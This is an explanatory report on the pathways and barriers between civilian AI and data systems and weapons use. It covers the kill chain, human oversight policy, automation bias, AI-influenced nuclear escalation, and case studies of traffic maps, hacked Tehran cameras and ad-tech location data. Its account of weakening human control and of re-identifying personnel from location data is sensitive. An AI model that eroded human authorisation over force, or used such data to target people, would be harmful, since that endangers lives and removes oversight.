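# Could civilian AI systems come to control weapons or start a nuclear war? Pathways and barriers

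## From a civilian program to a weapon: the steps in between

Many everyday programs use location data, which records where a device, vehicle or person was and when. Map apps use it to estimate traffic, delivery firms to route their vans, ambulance services to pick the nearest crew, and some phone games to place virtual creatures on real streets. Armed forces want the same kind of data because they cannot attack something until they know where it is. Repeated observations are more useful to them than single ones, because enough of them let an analyst reconstruct a "pattern of life", the routine of a person or group, such as where someone sleeps, which road they take in the morning and whom they meet.

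Knowing where a phone is, deciding that its owner is an enemy, having a missile within range and having the right to fire it are separate steps, and a program can have the first without any of the rest. The overlap feeds a common fear that a program that knows where everyone is will be connected to an army and will soon be choosing whom to kill, or launching missiles. That fear has a basis, but it treats the separate steps as one. For any particular civilian system, it makes sense to ask how far along the sequence it went, and what stopped it there or failed to stop it.

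### From finding a target to firing at it

The kill chain is the military's term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, and fixing means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough to hit. The staff then track it, and may have to fix it again if the sensors lose it. In the "target" stage, they check the target against the law of war and the list of places they must not strike, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This stage can take longer than any other. Engaging means sending an order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Assessing means examining what the strike did.

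That division suits an air operations centre, but it is awkward for following a civilian program. Its "target" stage combines recommending a target, choosing a weapon and giving permission, and software can be involved in each to a very different degree. A scale that separates them has six steps: observe, identify, recommend a target, match a weapon to it, authorise, release. One civilian example is a delivery company's routing program, which reads the positions of the vans and the addresses of the customers and works out which van should go where.

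1. Observe. The program already does this. Drivers' phones report their positions and the program stores the reports. All it needs is devices that report, though it is also blind to everyone who does not carry one.
2. Identify. A dot on the map now has to become a particular person or object of known status. The company knows which driver logged in on which phone and who ordered which parcel, so it can often put a name to a dot. It cannot tell whether the name belongs to a soldier, or whether the driver lent the phone to a cousin. U.S. Air Force doctrine asks for positive identification, from evidence such as visual recognition or electronic signals, before a target counts as valid.
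3. Recommend a target. Identification leaves a great many people and objects, and a recommendation needs a rule for which of them to attack first. The routing program does have a ranking rule, but it ranks by promised delivery time. Someone would have to put a military aim in its place. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe one such rule: flag a person whose pattern of life correlates with those of people already under suspicion. The list of suspects has to come from somewhere, and a parcel firm doesn't have one.
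4. Match a weapon. Oddly, this is the step that most resembles delivery work, since it means assigning a suitable unit to a job. What the program lacks is knowledge of the units. The Air Force's factors include range, weather, fuel, munitions, the enemy threat and the accuracy of the data on the target. The program would also need an estimate of what each weapon does to the building next door.
5. Authorise. More data will not get a program past this point. Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it. In Air Force doctrine the joint force commander can delegate that entitlement to the air component commander, who can delegate it further, to an officer in the operations centre; for certain sensitive targets it may stay above all of them. The routing program has no place in that chain, however good its predictions are.
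6. Release. Something physical has to happen. The routing program sends an instruction to a driver, and the driver turns the wheel. To release a weapon, software needs either an operator who carries out the order or an electronic connection to the weapon's own controls.

A system need not go through these steps in order. Software can help match weapons to targets without having identified anyone. An armed drone that spots something can find and fix it almost at once, and the remaining steps may follow without a lengthy approval. Autonomous weapons go furthest, because once someone has activated them, they select and engage targets with no further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even these weapons execute a general decision that people made in advance, for instance about which types of object to attack. People therefore give the authorisation earlier and in vaguer terms,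 and much of the debate about such weapons is over how vague it may be.

### What a civilian system can hand over

Four things can pass from civilian to military use: data, a trained model, software, and access to a general-purpose model under contract. They differ in what they contribute to the six steps and in how much say the original owner keeps over their use.

Data passes most easily from civilian to military use, because a company can sell its location records, or thieves can copy them, without anyone touching the program that collected them. Once sold, the copies can't be recalled. Such records help a military observe people and, with more work, identify them. They can also help it time an attack. Blanchard and Bruun mention an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert its operators when a person already on a target list reaches a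 given place.

A trained model contains what a learning program has extracted from its data, such as the ability to recognise a lorry in a photograph or continue a text. A military user can take an existing model and train it further. The American company Scale AI has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions that runs on a model from Meta and has purportedly been trained on military doctrine and the law of war. A developer that publishes a model for download may never find out who has adapted it. A model can also be used at steps where raw data cannot, because it produces suggestions.

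An army that adopts ordinary software, such as code for routing, mapping or messaging, gets a method but not the data to use with it. With a routing program, for example, it still has to enter its own units and targets. This kind of transfer is ordinary. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect in September 2026 directs the American military to look to existing software, open-source code and commercial products before it develops or acquires anything new.

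Access under contract mostly concerns general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, which companies build for many tasks and sell to both civilian and military customers. Because the supplier keeps control of the model, it can attach conditions to its use or decline to continue. How much this restrains the customer depends on whether other companies will supply a similar model. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven, an American system that identifies targets and proposes weapons while people approve the strikes. When Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the government barred it from serving the military and recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role.

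### What stands in the way

Some barriers are technical and make an act impossible or very hard, whatever anyone wants. A delivery van, for example, has no launcher. A weapon's computer on a separate network cannot take instructions from a program on the public internet. Some nuclear weapons contain a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents arming without the correct code. Engineers can remove such barriers by installing the hardware or connecting the networks, but this takes work and somebody has to decide to do it.

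Other barriers are institutional: law, military rules, contracts, and checks by staff. They work only as long as people follow them. The law of war, for example, applies to the people who use software, not to the software itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. If a program proposes an unlawful target, the officer who approves it may have broken the law.

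Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop, meaning that a weapon cannot fire at a target unless a person decides that it should. (With a human "on the loop", the weapon proceeds by itself and a person can stop it.) The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, demands "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not mean manual control. The directive does require testing and a senior review. Three high officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches the field. The deputy secretary can waive the review in case of urgent military need.

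Pentagon officials say that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes present practice, which can change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that the military had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier without announcing it. The new text anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

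Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of barrier keeps an AI system from controlling a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy keep a person in charge of them. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system decides. Switching from manual to auto-fire requires no new hardware, so an institutional barrier of this kind can be removed within hours.

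It can also erode for lack of staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main findings. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects are too few to say much about the rest, but the staffing figure doesn't depend on that sample. The division that helps teach the military its own guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people and, as of February, had filled three of the posts.

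### Influence without control

A program can strongly influence the use of force without controlling a weapon. A decision-support system may sort information, describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend actions, but a person formally decides. The legal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* lists proposing targets and calculating the expected harm to civilians among the possible tasks of such systems. On the scale above, a decision-support system can work at every step before authorisation while people still control authorisation and release.

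Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how a mistake leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, while the same error in a decision-support system does no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a real safeguard if they have the time, information and inclination to disagree.

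Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, makes human oversight a weaker safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors. It also finds that mishaps can still happen in organisations that work against the bias, especially when users are under stress. It is less clear how strongly the bias affects soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, reports that evidence on how militaries interact with AI is limited. It also examines the opposite problem, in which people distrust a machine too soon.

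Software that ranks targets also determines what an officer looks at. Even a sceptical officer, who can reject a suggestion on the screen, will find it much harder to consider something that never appeared there. The American rules have a gap here, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that are not weapons. A program that gives an officer a thousand recommendations therefore does not have to pass the senior review required for an armed drone that picks its own targets, although the law of war still binds the officer.

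A civilian map could also help to stop a strike. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies in target data for a person to review.

The gap between influence and control is widest for nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces by whoever is entitled to it, which in the United States is the president. Nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the US system as more than 250 components, from warning satellites and radars to command posts and radio links.

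A civilian program has no launch authority and would need access to the launch machinery to launch anything. But it could still contribute to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, most gravely towards nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general Jack Shanahan (2025) argues that language models used well outside the nuclear system can influence the assessments that eventually reach a president, who may not know that AI contributed to them. Every lock and code would work as intended, but the person with the authority to order a launch would do so based on a false picture of the situation. Shanahan considers this an underestimated risk, and arguably a more immediate one than it seems. He describes a possible route but gives no example of it happening. At the time of writing, he also saw no evidence that any nuclear state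 intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

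## Traffic maps in Ukraine and traffic cameras in Tehran

In February 2022 an American professor using Google Maps saw what turned out to be the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Four years later, according to several news organisations, Israel used Tehran's traffic cameras to prepare the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both cases involve ordinary road traffic and the idea of a pattern of life. Anyone could use the map, but it showed only rough traffic conditions along a road, whereas an intruder in the camera network could observe particular people in detail.

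### How phones become a traffic map

The traffic layer is the coloured lines that Google Maps draws over roads. A phone running the app sends Google its position and speed if the owner allows it. One phone's speed is a poor measure of traffic, because its owner may have stopped to buy petrol. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) explains that the company therefore combines the speeds of many phones in the same area. A later explainer from UTRC, a university transport research centre, adds that Google's algorithms discard odd cases, such as a postman who keeps stopping, and that a road gets a colour only when there is a minimum amount of data.

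Google also keeps a history of traffic on each road. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a Californian freeway where cars typically do 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning but only 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google uses this history to estimate what is normal for a road at a given hour and to fill gaps where few phones are sending data. According to Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts*, the company adds information from local transport departments and from users who report crashes or roadworks. The map shows flowing traffic in green, slower traffic in yellow, jams in red and heavy jams in dark red.

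Google designed the layer to reveal nothing about individuals. It combines data from many phones and permanently deletes the start and end of every trip, so that nobody can work out where an anonymous car came from or went. By contrast, the phone records that brokers sell for advertising let a buyer follow a single device. But the layer was public, so anyone could view the traffic on a road without being near it.

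### The jam outside Belgorod

Jeffrey Lewis, a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, investigates military activity using material anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite pictures. On 24 February 2022, he was watching Google Maps with a small team of research assistants and graduate students, Business Insider reported. At 3:15 a.m. local time, they noticed a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the Ukrainian border, and Lewis posted on Twitter that someone was on the move. President Vladimir Putin announced the attack on Ukraine hours later, according to *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (Culliford, Reuters, 2022).

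A jam at that hour is strange, but a crash or a closed lane could explain it. Lewis had a better explanation because his team already knew that a Russian unit was parked there. In Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, he described a radar image taken that Tuesday by the satellite company Capella Space, which showed columns of Russian armoured and heavy vehicles. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Google disables Maps live traffic in Ukraine following Russian invasion*, he wrote that the jam began exactly where those vehicles had been. He needed both sources to conclude that the unit had left, because the radar image showed only that it was ready to leave and the map showed only that some cars were stuck.

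Lewis thought the traffic data came from the phones of ordinary drivers who could not get onto the road because the army was using it. Many readers of the post assumed that Russian soldiers had forgotten to turn off their phones, which Lewis thought was almost certainly wrong. If he was right, the map showed the column only because it delayed civilians, and would not have shown the same column on an empty road. His explanation is a sensible inference, but he could not see the underlying data, and Google did not immediately answer Vice's questions about it.

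Two days later, an open-source analyst used the traffic layer and reports from the ground to suggest that Russian troops were advancing along an avenue in Kyiv. BGR's *Google Maps Live Traffic Data Was Disabled To Protect Ukraine Citizens* argues that the phones behind the traffic data could well have been soldiers', since it was night and the city was under curfew. That is also a guess, because the map's colours are the same whoever is holding the phones, and the reader has to infer who that is.

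Lewis told Vice that he and his fellow analysts had used large amounts of data to define normal "patterns of life", so that they catch any deviation immediately. Intelligence officers normally use the phrase for people, but Lewis was using it for a road. In both cases, analysts collect enough observations to learn what usually happens, then look for departures from it.

### What Google switched off

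Lewis admitted that his discovery would be "less cool" if the Russians used the same trick to spot a Ukrainian offensive. On 27 February, three days after the invasion began, Google confirmed that it had disabled the traffic layer for Ukraine, along with live information about how busy shops and restaurants were. The change applied worldwide. Culliford reported that drivers using turn-by-turn navigation in the area could still get live traffic information.

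It is less clear whose idea this was. Google (2022) wrote that it had acted after "consulting with multiple sources on the ground, including local authorities". Later accounts describe a request. CTech's *Waze resumes real-time traffic updates in Israel despite war* cites Reuters for the claim that Google complied with requests from the Ukrainian authorities, but the Reuters report from the time mentions only consultation. Google's wording may have been deliberate, because when it introduced air-raid alerts on Android phones the following month, it said plainly that Ukraine's government had asked for them. In *Google Maps, Waze disable live traffic data in Israel*, Morris (2023) could not establish whether the Ukrainian layer had come back by October 2023.

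By then Google had done much the same in Israel. Globes (2023) reported on 24 October that the company had halted live traffic displays the day before in Google Maps and Waze, a navigation app it owns. Waze also stopped showing the positions of other drivers. The block again applied worldwide, but anyone navigating to a particular place still got a route and an arrival time based on current traffic.

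Google did not say at first whether the Israeli military had asked it to turn off the live traffic display, or whether the change covered Israel, Gaza or both (ABC17 News, 2023). CTech later reported that Google's apps and Apple Maps had followed instructions from the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch. The concern was that the displays might reveal where security forces were moving or where rockets had landed. After two months, Waze restored its live traffic in coordination with the Command. Google Maps restored only the traffic along a user's own route, and Apple's display stayed off.

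### The cameras near Pasteur Street

Khamenei died on 28 February 2026, when Israeli jets bombed his compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran on the first day of a joint American and Israeli attack on Iran. Within days the Financial Times published an account of how Israel had found him, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). According to this account, Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was receiving their pictures on servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One camera was especially useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park their own cars.

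A car parked in the same place every day reveals its owner's working hours, and other cameras can show his route home. Algorithms added such details to a file on each guard, including his address, hours of duty, route to work and, most importantly, whom he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a pattern of life. The Financial Times does not explain how analysts used the files on the day, but knowing whom each guard protected could help them find leaders who kept their own movements secret. If the guards of several leaders turn up at the same compound on the same morning, the leaders are probably meeting there.

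An Israeli intelligence official told the newspaper that when you know a place well enough, "you notice a single thing that's out of place". Lewis similarly noticed something out of place on the road outside Belgorod.

There was too much video for people to watch. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Associated Press that intruders could always break into cameras, but humans then had to find a person in the footage (*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, Kang and Mednick, 2026). AI now does much of that searching. The cameras were only one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, and Israel had also penetrated Tehran's mobile phone networks. An Israeli source quoted by ABC15, an American television station, described an AI-powered "target production machine" that took in pictures, intercepted communications, satellite images and agents' reports, and produced a 14-digit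 grid coordinate.

The cameras and phone networks indicated that the meeting was going ahead, but this was not enough for a target of Khamenei's importance. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm with high certainty that the target is at the location and who is with him. The Americans had a human source, which the Financial Times calls more concrete. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) reports that the New York Times also credited the CIA with learning of the meeting. In that account, the two governments delayed their first strikes from Friday night to Saturday morning to target him. One of the Associated Press's sources said instead that they had brought the operation forward.

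### Who said what

Much of this story comes from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Financial Times | Associated Press | Officials speaking under their own names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years | Two anonymous people | One anonymous person, briefed on the operation | Mahmoud Nabavian, an Iranian member of parliament, said in September 2025 that Israel held "all the cameras at our intersections" |
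| One camera showed where people parked near the compound | One anonymous person | Two anonymous people | None |
| Algorithms helped to compile details about the guards | Stated without a source | The person briefed on the operation | None |
| The Americans had a human source | Two anonymous people | Not reported | None; the CIA declined to comment |
| American intelligence helped Israel carry out the strike | Two anonymous people and General Dan Caine | Not reported | Caine, chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff |

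The Associated Press published its investigation three weeks after the Financial Times. Its account, also from anonymous sources, is so similar, down to the parked cars, that the same people may have spoken to both. It therefore confirms the earlier report less strongly than a second report normally would.

The hacking itself is better supported, because Iranian officials complained about it before Khamenei's death, even though admitting it embarrassed their own side. Besides Nabavian, the Tehran city councillor Mehdi Abbasi confirmed in autumn 2025 that Israel had used images from the traffic cameras, according to Investor.bg's *Хакнати пътни камери са позволили наблюдение и локализация на Али Хаменей*. Jalopnik's *Israeli Spies Hacked Traffic Cameras* reports a similar warning from an Iranian general, Gholamreza Jalali, that security cameras had been sending images to outside servers.

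These men all spoke before the strike, so they could not comment on it. Caine spoke afterward, but mentioned only a "trigger event" that Israeli forces carried out with help from American intelligence. The Israeli military's statement of 1 March, as quoted in JNS's *Israel ‘hacked’ Tehran’s traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei’s location*, does not mention cameras either. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, did discuss the cameras with the Associated Press under his own name, but only in general terms. He said that seeing a person's face on a screen helps a commander decide to strike.

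Israel probably had access to the camera network, but it is much less certain how much the cameras contributed to this particular killing. Jalopnik found it odd that intelligence officers would reveal such a method. They might have wanted to frighten other leaders or to draw attention away from an informer, although mentioning the informer would have defeated the second purpose.

### How far each system went

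The traffic layer handled observation and contributed to identification on the six-step scale from observing to releasing a weapon. It showed that cars had stopped, and people with a radar image worked out why. The case ended with a post on Twitter. According to BGR, it was unclear whether live traffic data helped either army, since both probably had better information from satellites and drones.

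The cameras did much more to identify people than the traffic maps did. A traffic map shows that a road is jammed, while a camera can record someone's parked car or face. Google had designed its system so that nobody could pick out one phone, but Iran had built its camera system partly to identify people, and kept the pictures to itself until Israel took them.

Other systems handled the third step. A person familiar with Israel's methods told the Financial Times that Israeli analysts applied social network analysis, which examines who is connected to whom, to billions of data points to find unexpected centres of power and new targets. Such a program could use the camera footage without the camera system itself recommending any targets. ABC15's source said a team of people also had to validate the strike recommendations from the "target production machine". A recommendation was hardly necessary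 for Khamenei, who was already well known. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials told the Financial Times that killing him was a political decision.

No one describes a connection between a traffic camera and an aircraft, and the choice of weapon and moment depended on things the cameras could not change. Khamenei had two bunkers, and one of the people interviewed said Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either, but he was in his offices that morning. President Donald Trump had given the order for the American operation the previous afternoon, and the leaders of both countries had settled on a strike in daylight. Israeli jets then fired as many as 30 munitions at the compound.

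Cameras can be useful again in the last stage of the kill chain, when the military assesses the result of a strike. According to Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025), Iran tapped into private security cameras in Israel during the June 2025 war, and a former Israeli cybersecurity official said the Iranians were trying to find out where their missiles had hit.

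### Whom the off switch keeps out

Hiding a traffic layer is quick and easy, and it works against onlookers. Once the layer was gone, neither Lewis nor a Russian officer with a web browser could scan Ukraine's roads for unusual jams. Some traffic information remained because drivers inside the country still needed it, and BGR pointed out that this could help the Russians track the population's movements. But it was much less convenient than a map of the whole country.

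In Israel the apps kept collecting data for their route calculations while users could not see the traffic, as CTech reported. A software fault had a similar effect in July 2026, when the coloured lines disappeared from many users' screens but the traffic data and route calculations still worked, according to Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026). Google could therefore still see the traffic in both wars while the display was hidden, and an intruder in its systems might have seen it too. Nothing in the reports on either suspension suggests that Google passed the data to an army or that anyone stole them, but hiding the display would not have prevented either.

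Deleting data is a stronger barrier. When Google erases the start and end of a trip, neither Google nor a later intruder can retrieve them. This protects a driver's home address much better than a blank map does, but it does not hide a traffic jam in progress, which was all Lewis needed to see.

Tehran's traffic cameras had no public display to hide. The security researcher Matt Brown told Scientific American that he suspects the cameras were on a private network that outsiders could not reach from the open internet (*The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*). If he is right, Iran already had a technical barrier meant to keep strangers out, and it failed. The intruder could then see what the operator saw, or something close to it.

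Iran also had plenty of warning that its cameras could be hacked. Kang and Mednick describe a leak of footage from a Tehran prison in 2021 and a group's claim in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the cameras in June 2025 to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, an attack that injured the president, Masoud Pezeshkian. But switching the network off would have deprived the government of a tool it valued. It had installed tens of thousands of cameras in the capital in response to waves of protest, and it used cameras in the subway to identify women not wearing the mandatory headscarf.

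Switching off the camera itself, and not just a public display, shuts out the intruder, but the operator loses the picture too. Russia apparently decided that this was worth it. After Khamenei's death, Russian security services switched off surveillance cameras meant to protect Putin, according to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report from June.

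## Phone location data sold for advertising

The advertising industry sells records of individual phones' movements, which Google's traffic layer never showed. The seller is usually a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and resells it. Anyone who can pay may be able to buy these records, whereas Israel reportedly had to break into Tehran's cameras to follow particular bodyguards.

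### From an app to a broker

A weather app needs a phone's position to give a local forecast. Many apps also contain an outside company's code, called a software development kit, which can send that company the same position. A typical record contains coordinates, a time and the phone's advertising ID, a unique number that Apple's and Google's operating systems assign so that advertisers can recognise the device. Because different apps can read the same number, a company can link a morning record from a weather app to an evening one from a dating app. Wyden and Harrigan (2026), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman who have pressed the Pentagon about this trade, call the ID the "primary bridge" that links separate location records into one profile.

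Advertising auctions are a second source of records. When an app has advertising space to fill, an exchange describes the user to possible advertisers, whose software bids automatically. Reason's *Iran Used Ad Tracking To Hunt American Soldiers* (2026) gives the example of an offer to show an advertisement to a 29-year-old American man in England who likes photography, with his location and other identifiers included. Bidders need the description to decide how much to bid, so a company can lose every auction and still keep the data. Many exchanges forbid keeping it, but some brokers do so anyway. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, disciplined the broker Mobilewalla for this in 2025.

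Brokers then bundle the records and resell them, sometimes to other brokers, which makes it hard to trace where a record came from. According to 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel*, the Florida broker Datastream Group told Wyden's office that its data on Germany came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising company, but Eskimi denies any involvement. The number of apps makes tracing harder still. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a single dataset with 380 million locations from 137 countries and about 40,000 apps.

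### Why removing names is not enough

These records can identify a phone's owner without containing a name, because the places where a phone spends its nights and working days are usually enough to work out whose it is. Suppose that 40 working adults live in a block of flats, in a city where one worker in 400 has a job at a certain ministry, and that a phone spends its nights at the block and its days at the ministry. If homes and jobs are unrelated, the expected number of other residents who also work at the ministry is 39 divided by 400, or about 0.1, so there is roughly a 90% chance that the phone's owner is the only one. That chance is lower where colleagues live together, as soldiers do in barracks, but a third place, such as a child's nursery, can help distinguish them.

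Brokers sell far more than three points per phone. A sample that Datastream Group gave to journalists in Germany had 3.6 billion points for about 11 million advertising IDs, an average of about 330 per ID over two months, or five a day. In *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, Meineck and Dachwitz explain how the journalists identified the people behind some of the IDs, using a home address listed in the telephone directory and a workplace the same person had disclosed on social media.

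People who hide their employer are not much safer. The journalists identified an official at a field office of Germany's foreign intelligence service by matching where one phone was at night with where it was during the day, according to The Record's *US company's geolocation data transaction draws intense scrutiny in Germany*. Sherman (2025), in *Europe’s Data Broker Problem Threatens U.S. National Security*, reports that Irish journalists later contacted a parliamentary worker whose phone was in such a sample, and the worker confirmed the routes to and from work and the weekend's activities.

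### The phones at Büchel

To get the German sample, a netzpolitik.org journalist only had to fill in a form on Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that connects buyers with brokers, and have a short phone call. He gave his real name and his newsroom's address. Datastream Group then sent him the data free, as a preview of a subscription costing about $14,000 a month. The sample covered about eight weeks in late 2023. Some of the IDs and times were wrong, and Meineck and Dachwitz think the true number of phones was probably below 11 million.

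netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published their first findings in July 2024. That November, together with the American magazine WIRED, they turned to military and intelligence sites. They found 12,313 devices that appeared to have spent time at or near at least 11 such sites in Germany. Sherman (2024), in *Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security*, quotes their figures for individual bases. At Ramstein, an American air base that supports some drone operations, they counted 164,223 signals from nearly 2,000 devices, some of which they also tracked to the base's schools. At the Grafenwöhr training area, where American troops have trained Ukrainian soldiers, there were 191,415 signals from up to 1,257 devices.

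The most alarming site was Büchel, a German air base where the United States reportedly keeps as many as 15 nuclear weapons in underground bunkers. The sample contained 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside the base, or about 200 per device. From these, the journalists could map the main entrances, the busiest areas and people's routines after leaving. Sherman argues that even totals without device IDs would be dangerous, because they could show when a building is least occupied and least guarded. However, the records do not identify guards, so a spy would have to infer their shifts from phones that arrive and leave at regular hours, and would miss anyone whose phone shares no location data.

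Such a map could help someone choose when to approach the base, or whom to approach. The journalists followed four devices from Ramstein to brothels, which is information a blackmailer could use. But the records at Büchel contain only coordinates and times, with no codes and no connection to a bomb. An intruder who used them to get through the fence would still face the bunkers and the locks on the weapons themselves. The sample reaches the second step, identification, on the scale from observing a weapon to releasing one. If the data led to an attack on Büchel, the nuclear weapons would be among the targets, and the attacker would have to bring his own means of attack.

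### Central Command's answer

US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American military operations in the Middle East. On 14 April 2026, during the war with Iran, it said in written answers to Congress that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil US personnel in theater" (CENTCOM, 2026).

The answer does not name the adversary, give a date or place, or say whether anyone was attacked as a result. "Target or surveil" could mean anything from watching a barracks to bombing it. *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, from CSIS, a Washington research centre, presumes that the adversary was Iran and names China and Russia as the other suspects.

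Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress from both parties made the answer public on 28 May, in a letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer. They called it the first official confirmation that adversaries were using commercial location data to target American personnel in an active war zone. That is a little stronger than CENTCOM's statement that it had received reports of this. The lawmakers may know more than they can publish. Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *US military disables ad trackers amid concerns over troops’ safety* (Slayton, 2026) that he releases such letters to draw attention to urgent classified matters.

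The letter demanded that the Pentagon turn off the advertising ID on every phone it issues, require personnel to do the same on personal phones they bring onto bases or take overseas, and remove Google's Chrome browser from unclassified military devices. Google responded that Chrome had "industry leading security" and that the company had long supported stronger rules against data brokers, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data*.

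Iran is suspected of having used advertising data to identify hotels housing Americans in Iraqi Kurdistan, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Reason. The American military had evacuated many of its bases during the war and moved people into hotels and offices. Militias backed by Iran attacked several hotels in Iraqi Kurdistan with drones, but it is not clear which attacks, if any, relied on this data. Iran had other ways to find the troops. An Iranian phone company sent queries through the network that lets operators locate customers abroad, and people in several countries told Reason that it was an open secret which hotels housed Americans.

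The suspicion is still plausible, partly because a hotel is an easier target than a person. The broker in the Irish case offered a location feed delayed by 24 to 72 hours. That is useless for hitting a moving car, but phones kept in the same building every night will probably still be there three days later. Datastream Group advertised a faster stream of locations, "almost in real time".

### The military as a customer

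The Pentagon knew about this danger because a contractor had demonstrated it in 2016. Using location data from the open market, the contractor showed senior officers that phones had travelled from American bases to an abandoned cement factory in northern Syria, reportedly a staging area for special forces. Jacobs, in *The ad-tracking industry is exposing US soldiers on the battlefield*, names two of the bases, Fort Bragg and MacDill Air Force Base, and says the phones passed through Turkey on the way.

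The Pentagon then bought location data from the same contractor and other brokers, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cites press reports. In 2020 it emerged that a broker had been passing data from Muslim Pro, an app that gives prayer times and the direction of Mecca, to the American military. The app's makers said they had not known about this, and they ended the relationship. The Defense Intelligence Agency has told Congress that it buys phone location data, including data from inside the United States, and searches it without a warrant. Jacobs dates that disclosure to 2021, the lawmakers to 2022.

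European agencies also buy data. A paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists Norway's military intelligence service and the Dutch intelligence services among known buyers of personal data from commercial databases. It adds that the German government's stated reasons for a 2023 reform of its foreign intelligence service mention acquiring data from advertising databases.

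Governments therefore have a reason to keep the market open even though it exposes their own soldiers. Pentagon officials said in 2021 that their policies protected personnel while preserving the benefits of location data in low-risk situations. In Germany, the interior ministry opposed a proposal to stop the intelligence services from buying such data, according to heise online's *Media research*. The proposal was meant to keep public money from supporting the trade.

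### Phone bans and settings

Troops who leave their phones at home cannot be tracked through them on a base, but the American military has no general ban on bringing personal phones. CENTCOM wrote in April that personnel in its region could have and use personal smartphones. Under its December 2025 policy, they are told to turn off location functions when they do not need them, and the limits tighten as the threat level rises. That level has been at its highest since 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. CENTCOM also acknowledges in its guidance that turning off location functions does not always disable them completely. Slayton reports that troops have continued to use fitness apps and other services that record their location.

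Some units have stricter phone rules. Many deployed troops have to lock their phones away, and commanders can ban phones on sensitive missions. In July 2026, sources told Reuters that some troops in Jordan would have to surrender their phones within days, according to Mint's *Iran war*. The reason was a different leak, in which soldiers' videos were helping Iran see where its missiles had landed.

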